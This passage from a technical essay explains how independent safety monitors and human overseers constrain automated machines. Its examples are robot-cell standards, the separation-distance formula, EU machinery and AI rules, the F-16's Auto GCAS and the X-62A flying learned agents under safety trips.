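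Two people at two control panels could still endanger each other. The European Union requires that when one control position is in use, all the others are disabled except for their stop controls. KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting. Its *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an article on the standard's final draft, notes that this rule includes stations for remote access. An engineer in another building can therefore stop the arm but can't take control of it from the technician by sending a higher-priority command, as would be possible with the ROS arbiter described earlier.

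### With a technician inside

Someone who has to see the gripper close on a casting needs the arm to move while the door is open. This means suspending the very interlock that protects people in automatic operation. The European Union permits it if the selector does four things at once:

- It disables all other modes.
- It allows dangerous motion only while a person keeps holding a control.
- It allows this motion only under reduced risk, and prevents one movement from setting off a chain of others.
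- It prevents anyone from starting a dangerous motion by triggering the machine's sensors, deliberately or by accident.

The last condition matters in the palletising cell because a casting that breaks the light beam at the end of the conveyor normally triggers the next grasp. A technician who leans across that beam must not set the arm moving. If the selector can't meet all four conditions, it must activate other measures that keep the work area safe.

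The technician keeps hold of an enabling device, a three-position switch on the handheld unit. Shida (2026), in *What evolving robot standards mean for implementations of cobots*, describes how it works. The arm can move only while the technician holds the switch in its middle position, and it stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder. A two-position switch wouldn't stop the arm in the second case, and someone who panics or gets an electric shock may clench a hand instead of opening it. After a hard squeeze, relaxing the grip to the middle position doesn't let the arm move again. The technician has to release the switch completely and start over.

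The switch permits motion, but the technician also has to press a motion key on the unit to move the arm. The person holding the switch has a veto that takes effect by default, because doing nothing stops the arm. The joystick in the ROS example worked the other way round, since the navigation software started driving again when the person let go.

Shida works for a company that makes these switches, but the rule he describes also appears in the KAN article. The handheld unit of any "Class II" robot must have such a switch. Class I covers only very weak robots, whose moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg, exert no more than 50 newtons and travel no faster than 250 mm/s. A risk assessment determines whether these robots need the switch. A tablet that can only display quality data needs neither an enabling device nor an emergency stop, because it cannot control the arm's motion.

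The arm must also move slowly; IBF Solutions gives the limit for reduced speed as 250 mm/s. If the technician takes half a second to notice a wrong movement and let go, the arm travels 12.5 cm at that speed before it starts to brake. At 2 m/s it would travel a metre, and the enabling device would be of little use to somebody standing next to the arm.

Earlier editions also had a high-speed manual mode for watching a process with some protection switched off. KAN reports that the revision no longer permits it, while ANSI's summary still lists it among the modes. KAN is probably right, because its account comes from a machine safety expert describing the final draft, while ANSI's page still has a caption about the 2011 edition. A cell designer who wants to use such a mode would have to check the published text.

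### Emergency, protective and normal stops

The cell's stops differ in who or what triggers them. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a red button. A safeguard, such as the door interlock or a laser scanner, triggers a protective stop automatically. Releasing the enabling device also causes a protective stop. A normal stop is for ordinary use, such as at the end of a shift. ISO added it as a safety function in the 2025 edition, according to IBF Solutions, so that the arm would stop without dropping its load and workers would have less reason to misuse the emergency stop.

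A separate classification in IEC 60204-1 describes how the machine comes to rest. ISO 10218 relies on that standard, which covers the electrical equipment of machines.

| Stop category | How the arm stops | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system cuts the power at once, and mechanical brakes stop the arm | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm under control, and then the control system cuts the power | Off |
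| 2 | The motors slow the arm under control and hold it in place | On |

Category 0 relies on the fewest components, but the arm may swing off its planned path while the brakes take hold. Category 1 keeps the arm on its path and strains the mechanism less. But it depends on the motor drives, so a careful design checks that the arm is slowing down and cuts the power if it isn't. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

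A Category 2 stop is convenient when the arm only has to pause, because the arm can resume at once and doesn't sag under its load. But the motors stay live, so a single software error could start the arm moving again. The European Union therefore requires the machine to monitor and maintain the standstill during such a stop, which it calls an "operational stop". If the monitor detects the arm drifting, it can cut the power.

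Stop controls take priority over start controls. The emergency stop must work in every mode, but some protective stops don't have to. In manual mode, for example, an open door no longer stops the arm, and the enabling device provides that protection instead. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if it wouldn't reduce the risk, and cutting the power can itself be dangerous, as with a balancing robot that would fall over. The European Union calls emergency stops a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. A person already caught in the machine may be unable to reach the button.

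### Why releasing the button must not restart the arm

An emergency-stop button stays engaged after someone presses it, and the stop command lasts until a person deliberately releases the button. Releasing it must only permit a restart, and someone then has to start the arm with a separate action.

Restarting the arm after a stop takes a second action beyond the reset, because the person resetting it may not know why it stopped. Suppose a technician presses a stop button inside the cell and crawls behind the pallet to free a casting, and a colleague outside sees an idle machine and resets it. If the reset restarted the arm, the colleague would have started it without meaning to and without checking the cell. The second action gives the colleague another chance to look inside, but this doesn't help if they can't see behind the pallet. The European Union therefore requires that the operator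 can make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevents a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal early enough for people to leave or prevent the start.

In automatic mode, a machine may restart without human action if this creates no hazard, so the Omron robot in the warehouse example can resume two seconds after a person steps out of its laser's view. This condition is easier to meet with a scanner that monitors the whole danger zone than with a door switch, which can't detect whether the person who opened the door has come out.

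The machine must not start unexpectedly when the power or network fails or comes back. A failure must not prevent a stop that someone has already ordered, and the protective devices must either remain fully effective or trigger a stop.

### How far away a person has to be

Some cells have no fence. ISO 10218 no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work near an arm depends on the whole application. ISO gives the examples of a hot metal bolt, a small payload that can do harm, and a box of paper tissues, a large one that is harmless. The standard describes three safety functions for shared spaces. Hand-guided control lets a person lead the arm. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force and pressure on the body below set limits. Speed and separation monitoring stops the arm before a person can reach it.

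Separation monitoring needs a minimum distance. ISO first published the formula in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, and the 2025 edition covers the separation distance in a binding annex to Part 2. As Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain, external observer systems in the cell provide this function. If the measured distance falls below S, the monitor stops the arm:

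S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms are distances that the person and the arm cover. Here v_h is the person's speed towards the arm, v_r is the arm's speed towards the person, T_r is the time the system takes to react and T_s is the time the arm then takes to stop. At constant speeds, the person covers S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s), because they may keep walking until the arm stops. The arm covers S_r = v_r T_r before it begins to brake, and S_s while braking. If the speeds vary, integrals over the same periods replace these products.

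C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a part of the body can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it. Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position, and Z_r is the possible error in the arm's.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds. The intrusion allowance is 0.2 m and the two measurement errors total 0.1 m.

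| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking, S_h | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Arm before braking, S_r | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Arm while braking, S_s | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion, C | given | 0.20 m |
| Measurement errors, Z_d + Z_r | given | 0.10 m |
| Minimum distance, S | | 1.19 m |

The formula resembles the Simplex switching rule for the robot and the shelf, except that the obstacle is now a person walking towards the robot. The person's movement accounts for more than half of the result.

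The inputs need checking as carefully as the sum. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, also uses 1.6 m/s as the standard's walking speed, but a running person is faster. The braking term assumes that the arm slows at a steady rate. If the arm kept most of its speed until the last moment, it would cover almost 0.30 m instead of 0.15 m. A designer should therefore use measured stopping distances, for which Part 1 sets out a method. The arm must also be unable to exceed the assumed 1.0 m/s during the reaction time, whatever the planner commands.

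The intrusion allowance of 0.2 m is the most doubtful figure. It suits a light curtain with closely spaced beams, which detects a hand soon after it crosses. A laser scanner near the floor detects legs, and a person can lean far over the edge of its field. For a horizontal field, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, to which Part 2 refers, sets the allowance at 1,200 mm minus 0.4 times the height of the scanning plane, and never less than 850 mm. With a scanner 200 mm above the floor, the allowance is 1.12 m, which raises the minimum distance from 1.19 m to 2.11 m.

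Changing the other inputs gives these results, with the arm braking at the same rate as before:

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 m |
| Reaction time of 0.2 s | 1.45 m |
| Arm moving at 2.0 m/s | 2.22 m |
| Arm moving at 0.25 m/s | 0.61 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the separation distance, since both the person and the arm keep moving. A slow camera system can therefore require more floor space than a fast laser. The last row shows why an arm can slow down in steps as somebody approaches and keep working, instead of stopping whenever a person comes within 1.19 m.

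For fixed machinery, Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* gives the standard's 2024 general formula for separation distance as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z, where K is the speed of the person's body, T the total time to stop, D_DS the reaching allowance and Z a supplement. The formula has no term for the machine's own travel, because a press or a saw doesn't move towards the person.

### Performance levels and redundant channels

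A distance of 1.19 m protects nobody if the relay that should cut the power has welded itself shut. ISO 13849-1 therefore grades each safety function by the average probability per hour that it fails dangerously. The grades, called performance levels (PL), run from a to e, and e is the strictest. IBF Solutions lists default levels for several functions in a robot cell:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Functions with this default |
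|---|---|---|
| PL c | at least 10⁻⁶, below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Emergency stop |
| PL d | at least 10⁻⁷, below 10⁻⁶ | Protective stop, enabling function, reduced speed |

A thousand cells that each run for 6,000 hours a year run for six million hours in total. At the upper limit of PL d, a given safety function would fail dangerously about six times a year across all of them, and at the upper limit of PL c about 18 times. Such a failure hurts somebody only if the function is needed at the time. The lower grade suits the emergency stop because that button is a backup, whereas the technician relies on the enabling device throughout the work inside the cell.

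The 2011 edition required the safety-related control functions to meet PL d with a "category 3" architecture, which is unrelated to the stop categories. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, which in practice requires two channels. An emergency-stop button, for example, has two contacts that open separate circuits, either of which can cut the power. The two channels must also check each other, because otherwise one could fail unnoticed and leave the cell with a single channel for years.

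Redundancy helps only to the extent that the channels fail independently. If each of two independent channels has a one in a thousand chance of being broken when someone presses the button, both will be broken one time in a million. If 2% of the faults affect both channels at once, for instance because water gets into a shared connector, the chance that both are broken rises to about one in 50,000.

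The 2025 edition is more flexible because it lets a designer adopt the default level for each function or derive another from a detailed risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the annex containing these levels informative, but ISO lists it as normative, so a designer who claims to follow the standard has to use one of the two methods. KAN says the aim was to match the requirements to each application's risk while still getting similar results for comparable applications.

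### Keeping the safety functions apart from the planner

These functions all work independently of the grasp planner. A safety controller with its own inputs measures the arm's speed, reads the door switch and the enabling device, and can cut the power whatever the planner commands. As in Simplex, the safety functions are kept separate because engineers can verify the simple part but not the learned model. Testing the model for a million hours would take over a century on a single machine, and would have to start again after an update.

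Keeping the planner separate from the safety monitor also makes the planner easier to update, as in the drone standard. Under the Machinery Regulation, a software change to a machine can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer hadn't planned for it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing one, and the machine then needs further protection. A new grasp model is less likely to meet these conditions if it still can't exceed the speed limit or move the arm while the door is open.

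The separation must also withstand attacks. According to KAN, functions that can affect safety, such as starting, stopping and changing safety settings, generally need a higher level of cybersecurity than the rest of the control system. Otherwise, an attacker who broke into the planning computer could raise the speed limit and then command the higher speed.

A safety controller that keeps the arm below 250 mm/s can still let the planner hold out a hot bolt to the technician. The designer has to anticipate this hazard in the application's risk assessment, which is harder when the planner can take on new tasks.

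### Mobile machines and their supervisors

If a manufacturer mounts the arm on a mobile platform, the Machinery Regulation covers the hazards of the platform's movement, which ISO 10218 does not. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). It excludes most road vehicles and aircraft, which have their own laws.

The Regulation introduces the role of supervisor for machines that drive and work without a permanent operator. *The new machinery regulation is published*, by the European farm machinery manufacturers' association CEMA, describes the supervisor as the person who monitors the robot in autonomous mode. The robot must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop and restart it.

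The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position. The supervisor may give these orders only if the protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves, directly or through a camera. The machine must still perform its safety functions by itself when it follows such an order, so the supervisor can't drive it into someone by overriding the monitor. If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine must not operate.

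The alerts must cover current or impending dangerous situations that require the supervisor to intervene. But the Regulation doesn't set a maximum response time or limit how many machines one person may supervise. A supervisor watching twenty robots could hardly identify and stop the right one within two seconds of an alert. Protection against collisions therefore has to come from the machine's own sensors or from a fence around its working area.

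### How the AI Act treats machinery

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 originally covered AI in machinery directly. If an AI system served as a safety component and the machine needed an outside assessment, the system counted as "high-risk" and had to meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. Manufacturers objected that they had to satisfy two overlapping laws. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly.

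The requirements are supposed to return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add rules for high-risk AI that reflect those in the AI Act and ensure a consistent level of protection. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Until dedicated standards exist, manufacturers can follow the standards written for the AI Act.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the change with the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. The article argues that for two years no equivalent AI-specific rules will govern such a system, and that standards can't replace legal duties. The first point is true, but moving machinery between lists isn't the main cause, because the same law also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in all the other listed products to 2 August 2028. If the Commission missed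 its deadline, the move would leave machinery without rules that applied to those other products. Meanwhile, as EUROGIP points out, the general safety requirements for machinery still apply in full.

Whether the future rules cover a learned planner depends partly on how much authority it has over people's safety. The European Union now defines a safety component as a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. AI that only improves performance or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would be dangerous. The grasp planner behind the fence is probably not a safety component, because the safety controller stops the arm if someone opens the door. If the same model had to recognise people and steer a mobile robot around them, with no independent monitor, it would almost certainly be one.

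## Auto GCAS: a monitor that takes the controls from a fighter pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes the controls from a fighter pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and hands them back. The pilot takes the planner's place in the Simplex scheme, and the fallback is a fixed pull-up manoeuvre. The US Air Force began installing it on F-16s in September 2014, and the F-35 followed in 2019.

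The system addresses one kind of accident, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Some of these pilots are distracted or have lost their sense of which way is up, and others have fainted because a hard turn reduced the blood flow to their brains.

Before Auto GCAS, the F-16 had six different warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour didn't change, the programme manager Amy Burns told Air Force Magazine. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. Pilots also got so many false warnings that they ignored them or switched the systems off, according to Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998).

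### Predicting the escape

A jet diving at a mountain may be perfectly safe if it still has room to pull up. Auto GCAS therefore predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre starting now, and keeps repeating the prediction. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, and Burns describe the main steps:

1. Satellite and inertial navigation locate the jet on a digital terrain map, which the pilot loads before take-off.
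2. The system scans the terrain ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points.
3. It computes the path of the escape, which is always the same: roll the wings level, then pull up at 5 g, a load of five times the force of gravity.
4. When the computed path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot flies the escape.
5. Once the jet is clear of the terrain, the pilot gets the controls back.

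The prediction has to match the aircraft's condition at that moment. A prototype that a US-Swedish team flew in 1998 tracked the fuel burned, the weight and drag of the weapons, and the computer's delays, according to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account by a reporter who flew in the back seat. At low speeds the wings can't produce 5 g, so the system plans for as little as 2 g. It also can't move the throttle, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016), so it has to use whatever engine power the pilot has set.

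The height that the escape needs depends mostly on speed and dive angle. If we leave out the roll and treat the speed as constant, the height lost in the pull-up is

h = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, γ the dive angle and n the load, here 5. This gives the following heights:

| Speed | 10° dive | 30° dive | 55° dive |
|---|---|---|---|
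| 300 knots | 30 ft | 260 ft | 810 ft |
| 450 knots | 70 ft | 590 ft | 1,820 ft |
| 650 knots | 140 ft | 1,230 ft | 3,790 ft |

A system that intervened at a fixed 1,000 feet would constantly interrupt a pilot making shallow attack runs and would act far too late in a steep dive at 650 knots. The F-22 programme nevertheless chose a preset altitude instead of the terrain scan, but kept the automatic recovery manoeuvres.

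### Why avoiding the ground comes third

The designers ranked three requirements, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, sets out in order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation.
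3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Suplisson (2015) explains in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* that preventing crashes, the system's purpose, comes third because it depends on the other two aims. A pull-up that might steer the jet into a hillside is worse than no pull-up, and a system that keeps interrupting the mission won't prevent any crashes once the pilot has switched it off.

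The first requirement determines whether the system may act at all. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an effort to build open-source versions, gives the example of a system that can't verify the aircraft's attitude (which way it is pointing and banking) and so does not intervene, even though the aircraft may be about to crash.

The other two requirements determine when the system acts. Suplisson measures this by the "time available", which reaches zero at the last moment when the escape would still clear the ground. Acting earlier would allow for small errors in the map or the prediction, but under the second requirement the system must wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, which flight tests showed happens with 1.5 seconds available. The escape must therefore begin with less time than that, and Burns says the team designed it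 to begin with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds available. In a dive that loses 900 feet of height per second, this leaves a margin of about 225 to 720 feet.

Suplisson's definition of the 1.5 seconds makes more sense than Air Force Magazine's, which treats it as time before impact. A jet in a steep dive may be many seconds from the ground when its last chance to pull up passes.

### How test pilots measured a nuisance

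A nuisance activation of Auto GCAS can be a false alarm or a pull-up that comes too early, before an alert pilot would act. What counts as too early depends on a pilot's judgement, so the team had to measure that judgement.

From January to October 1997, test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base dived an F-16 towards the ground and triggered an automatic recovery at a height where they felt comfortable. Suplisson reports that they repeated each dive from the same starting conditions, triggering the recovery at a lower height each time as long as the previous one had felt acceptable, and rated their anxiety after each dive. Because the autopilot flew every recovery the same way, differences in flying technique didn't affect the results. The boundary between nuisance and acceptable recoveries was 1.5 seconds of time available.

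Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call this interval the "nuisance budget". Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, which can't work for both shallow and steep dives. Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the biggest reason they trusted the system was that it avoided false alarms. It also helped that the roll and 5 g pull-up matched their training.

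The 1998 prototype performed more than 350 manoeuvres in 29 test flights. During the reporter's flight, the pilot flew through desert hills at about 200 feet and more than 520 knots without a nuisance activation. Shapiro reports that a later programme, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. This is good evidence that the manoeuvre works, but the nuisance boundary comes from several test pilots who knew that they were about to dive at the ground. The late trigger would still be acceptable to an ordinary pilot who wanted to pull up earlier in bad weather, but a pilot used to flying lower than the testers might find it too early.

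Auto GCAS could also change how pilots fly. Two arrowheads move towards each other on the pilot's display as an automatic pull-up approaches, and meet when it begins. The test pilots liked this, but Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground. The system is designed to act only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. If pilots began to wait for it, it would become their normal way of avoiding the ground instead of a backup.

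### An unconscious student at 652 knots

On 5 May 2016, a foreign student pilot with the call sign Ocho was training over the south-western United States, with an instructor in a second F-16. He rolled into a hard turn and fainted at about 8.3 g, with the engine in full afterburner. The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death* gives most of the figures from the cockpit recording, and Jalopnik's *Watch An F-16 Save The Life Of Its Unconscious Pilot* adds the 55-degree dive:

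| Time after loss of control | Altitude above sea level | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | just over 17,000 ft | The student fainted and the nose began to drop |
| 22 s | 12,320 ft | The instructor radioed "recover" as the jet passed 587 knots |
| 24 s | 10,800 ft | He called again, with the jet in a 55-degree dive |
| about 26 s | 8,760 ft | Auto GCAS took over at 652 knots |
| just under 30 s | about 4,370 ft | The jet was recovering from its dive |

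The time of the takeover is estimated from the rate of descent. Ocho later told the test team that he woke to hear "recover", was confused for about a second, saw the ground and pulled back on the stick. By then Auto GCAS had begun its 5 g manoeuvre, and his pull briefly took the load above that level.

The instructor recognised the danger about four seconds before Auto GCAS acted, but he could intervene only by radio, and the student couldn't hear him. He had the information and the time to prevent a crash, but he had no authority over the controls of the student's jet.

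The lowest reading on the radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, was 2,940 feet. If the ground was roughly level, the jet was about 7,300 feet above it when the system took over, or some eight seconds from impact. By the formula above, the pull-up alone needed about 3,800 feet, not counting the roll. The jet lost about 4,400 feet, so a system that waited until 1.5 seconds before impact would have acted too late to save the pilot.

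The remaining 2,940 feet seems large for a last-moment rescue. Part of that margin came from Ocho's own pull. The terrain profile also uses the highest points in the scanned area, so the computer may have been avoiding higher ground than the jet passed over.

### Twelve saves and an unexplained crash

*Auto GCAS*, an undated page by Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in 12 incidents. The page's text about the F-35 dates from about 2019, but the count must be more recent, because in 2021 a company spokesperson gave Popular Science a total of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots (*Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The Air Force is still extending the system on the F-16, according to its article *Airmen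 work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

Counting an event as a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. In two cases from 2020, the pilots woke during the automatic pull-up and helped to complete it. The Air Force Safety Center judged that they would have acted too late on their own. This standard seems reasonable, and it is stricter than counting every activation.

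The Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes of this type. The FAA VAIL Project says that the F-16 had not had one in the more than eight years since the system was installed. That claim is hard to reconcile with the death of a pilot from the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, on 4 April 2018.

The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes how the pilot pulled an F-16CM into a descending half-loop, reached 8.56 g and fainted. When he stopped controlling the jet, it was about 3,500 feet above the ground and descending at 640 feet per second. About two seconds later, it passed 2,300 feet, below which recovery was impossible. He began to move the controls again after about five seconds, at roughly 400 feet, and hit the ground a second later. The range safety officer radioed him to recover just as the jet hit the ground.

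The board's account of the crash sequence doesn't mention Auto GCAS, so it doesn't show whether the jet lacked the system, the pilot had switched it off or it failed to act. Auto GCAS is meant for emergencies like this one, in which the pilot lost consciousness in a working aircraft. The claim of a perfect record can therefore be true only if the system wasn't operating on this jet.

### The argument for taking over without asking

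Inagaki and Sheridan make the general case for such takeovers with a driver who hasn't braked even though the car ahead has slowed sharply. A computer can warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. Write d for the probability that it recognises a real danger, m for the probability that it correctly detects that the driver isn't acting, and r for the probability that the driver responds to a warning. Assuming that the first two judgements fail independently, the probability of preventing the accident is:

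- with a warning: d × m × r
- with automatic braking: d × m

Since r can't be more than 1, automatic braking is at least as effective as a warning. If d is 0.98, m is 1 and the driver responds to 80% of warnings, warnings prevent about 78% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 98%. For an unconscious pilot, r is zero, so improving the warning wouldn't help.

The machine may also detect danger where there is none. A false warning and a false takeover are equally likely in this model, but the takeover does more harm, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest the computer could reduce false alarms by waiting to collect more information. Waiting makes a warning less useful because the driver has less time to respond. Automatic braking doesn't have this problem as long as the car still has room to stop.

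Auto GCAS relies on the same idea. It acts on the assumption that the pilot is unaware of the danger, and waiting makes that assumption much more likely to be correct, since an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The delay thus improves both judgements in the model, of whether the danger is real and whether the person is dealing with it.

The model leaves out how common real emergencies are. Suppose one low pass in 100,000 would end in a crash, and the monitor wrongly intervenes in one safe pass in 1,000. Pilots would experience about 100 needless pull-ups for every real rescue, and many would switch the system off. An automatic takeover with a high rate of false alarms could save fewer lives than a warning, even if it works better in every emergency. The designers were therefore right to rank non-interference above collision avoidance.

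People also object more to some takeovers than to others. In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change they wanted to make, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Auto GCAS resembles the automatic braking when the pilot is unconscious. When a disoriented pilot pulls towards the ground, believing it is the sky, the system has to oppose the pilot's inputs. The case for respecting the pilot's wishes then seems stronger, even though following them would be fatal.

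### Should the pilot have the last word?

F-16 pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the 1998 team at first let them override the automatic pull-up at any time. Testing then showed that an override of 0.3 seconds in the wrong direction could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet of height. The team responded by locking the pilot out of roll and yaw during the manoeuvre, but still let the pilot pull up harder. To cancel the manoeuvre, the pilot had to press a paddle switch at the base of the stick or push the stick with 19 pounds of force.

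These details describe the prototype, but the system now in service also lets a pilot pull harder than it does or disable it. In the first save, the pilot pulled 7 g, and the jet recovered at a higher altitude than it would have under Auto GCAS alone.

This arrangement lets the pilot override the system, but only through a deliberate action, because ordinary stick movements are poor evidence of what a pilot wants when the pilot may be half-conscious or upside down. Inagaki and Sheridan also favour letting a machine take control and a person take it back, partly because the machine may be wrong. A terrain map can contain errors, and protective functions that acted on false sensor data have endangered airliners, as happened with MCAS and on Qantas Flight 72.

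A disoriented pilot can press the override paddle too. Removing the override would save that pilot but might kill one whose system had failed, and too few cases are public to calculate which would happen more often. I would keep it. An unconscious pilot is very unlikely to press the paddle, so the most common argument for removing the override, that an unconscious pilot can't make good decisions, doesn't apply.

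In practice, the pilot makes the more important decision before the emergency. Once Auto GCAS triggers, the pilot has less than a second before it is too late to escape, which is hardly enough time to judge whether the computer is right. But pilots can switch the system off during operations, and those in Ocho's squadron are briefed on what it does. A pilot who leaves it on has accepted in advance that it may take over without further approval. That makes the takeover easier to justify than one by a system that the person doesn't know about or can't turn off.

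The case for automatic takeover is weaker for large aircraft. A fighter can delay its escape because it climbs so well, but Suplisson notes that a transport aircraft might have to start climbing miles before a mountain, when its crew may still intend to turn. She proposes adding sideways escape maneuvers, which could begin later. Large military aircraft also carry at least two pilots, so one may notice what the other misses, although such crews still sometimes fly into the ground. When she wrote, nobody had measured how late an automatic takeover must be for those crews to accept it.

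## The X-62A: a learned agent flying under safety limits and a safety pilot

Auto GCAS monitors a human pilot. On the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, a machine-learned program called an agent can fly the jet, and both an automatic monitor and a human safety pilot can take control from it. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that first flew in 1992 as a test aircraft named VISTA. Its "variable stability system" moves the control surfaces so that the jet responds to the stick like a different aircraft, such as an F-22 or a drone. Experimental control software can be dangerous, so the designers included a way to switch it off in flight, which later made the jet well suited to testing learned agents. An upgrade completed in 2022 added computing power and the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS),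 through which an agent can fly the jet.

### From the agent to the control surfaces

The crew has to put the agent in command deliberately. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the pilot first flies to the right height and speed. The person in the front seat then loads a simulated aircraft, the pilot engages the simulation, and the person in front uses a tablet to load an agent into SACS. Autonomous flight starts when someone pushes a button in the cockpit.

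Published descriptions each cover part of the path that a command takes from there. Together they suggest this order for a command such as a roll to the left:

1. The agent receives the state of the jet and its opponent, and outputs a command.
2. In the dogfight tests, a program called ADOM connected the agent to the jet. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that wrote it, also built in training rules and safety protocols.
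3. SACS translates the command into lower-level ones.
4. The variable stability system works out which movements of the control surfaces would make the F-16 respond as the simulated aircraft would.
5. The F-16's own flight control computer receives these actuator commands. It passes them on unless a monitor or the pilot has disengaged the experimental system.

The last two steps come from Thurling and Landers's *VISTA* (2001), a set of slides that predates the upgrade. But *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022), by Calspan, a contractor that works on the jet, confirms that the new software runs alongside the original flight control computer. That computer is the arbiter, and neither the agent nor the people who update the agent can change it.

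### What happens when a safety trip fires

The monitor is a set of "safety trips" dating from the 1990s, which monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental system, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told the publication that the situation still looks bad for a moment after a trip and then slowly improves.

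In the X-62A's fallback, the F-16's ordinary flight controls steady the jet and the safety pilot then has to fly it, whereas a Simplex system would hand it to a verified controller. If the jet was imitating a drone, it also goes back to handling like an F-16, so the pilot takes over an aircraft that responds differently from the one the agent was flying.

In 2001, the experimental system could operate only between −2.44 and +6.8 g, while an ordinary F-16 can pull 9 g. A safety trip at 6.8 g therefore occurs well before the airframe is in danger.

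As in Simplex, the independent monitor lets engineers fly an agent that nobody has verified. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, called the trip system key to faster testing because the team could update an agent and fly it again within hours. *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* (Hatch, 2023) gives the shortest turnaround as 14 hours. The crew could also switch between versions of an agent in flight.

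### The dogfights of 2023

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used the jet in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, where dogfighting served as a hard test of whether people can trust an autonomous aircraft. The agents trained in billions of simulated fights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. The team added such rules before the live fights.

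Agents first flew the jet in December 2022, against simulated opponents. In September 2023 they flew dogfights against a real F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 flights before the dogfights, whereas Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) counts 21 from December 2022 through September 2023, which would include at least some of the dogfights.

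The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably their combined speed as they flew towards each other, or about 600 miles per hour each. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the X-62A flew at Mach 2, which is implausible in a dogfight. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, two jets on a collision course would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot would have had almost no time to notice a wrong turn, disengage the agent and steer away.

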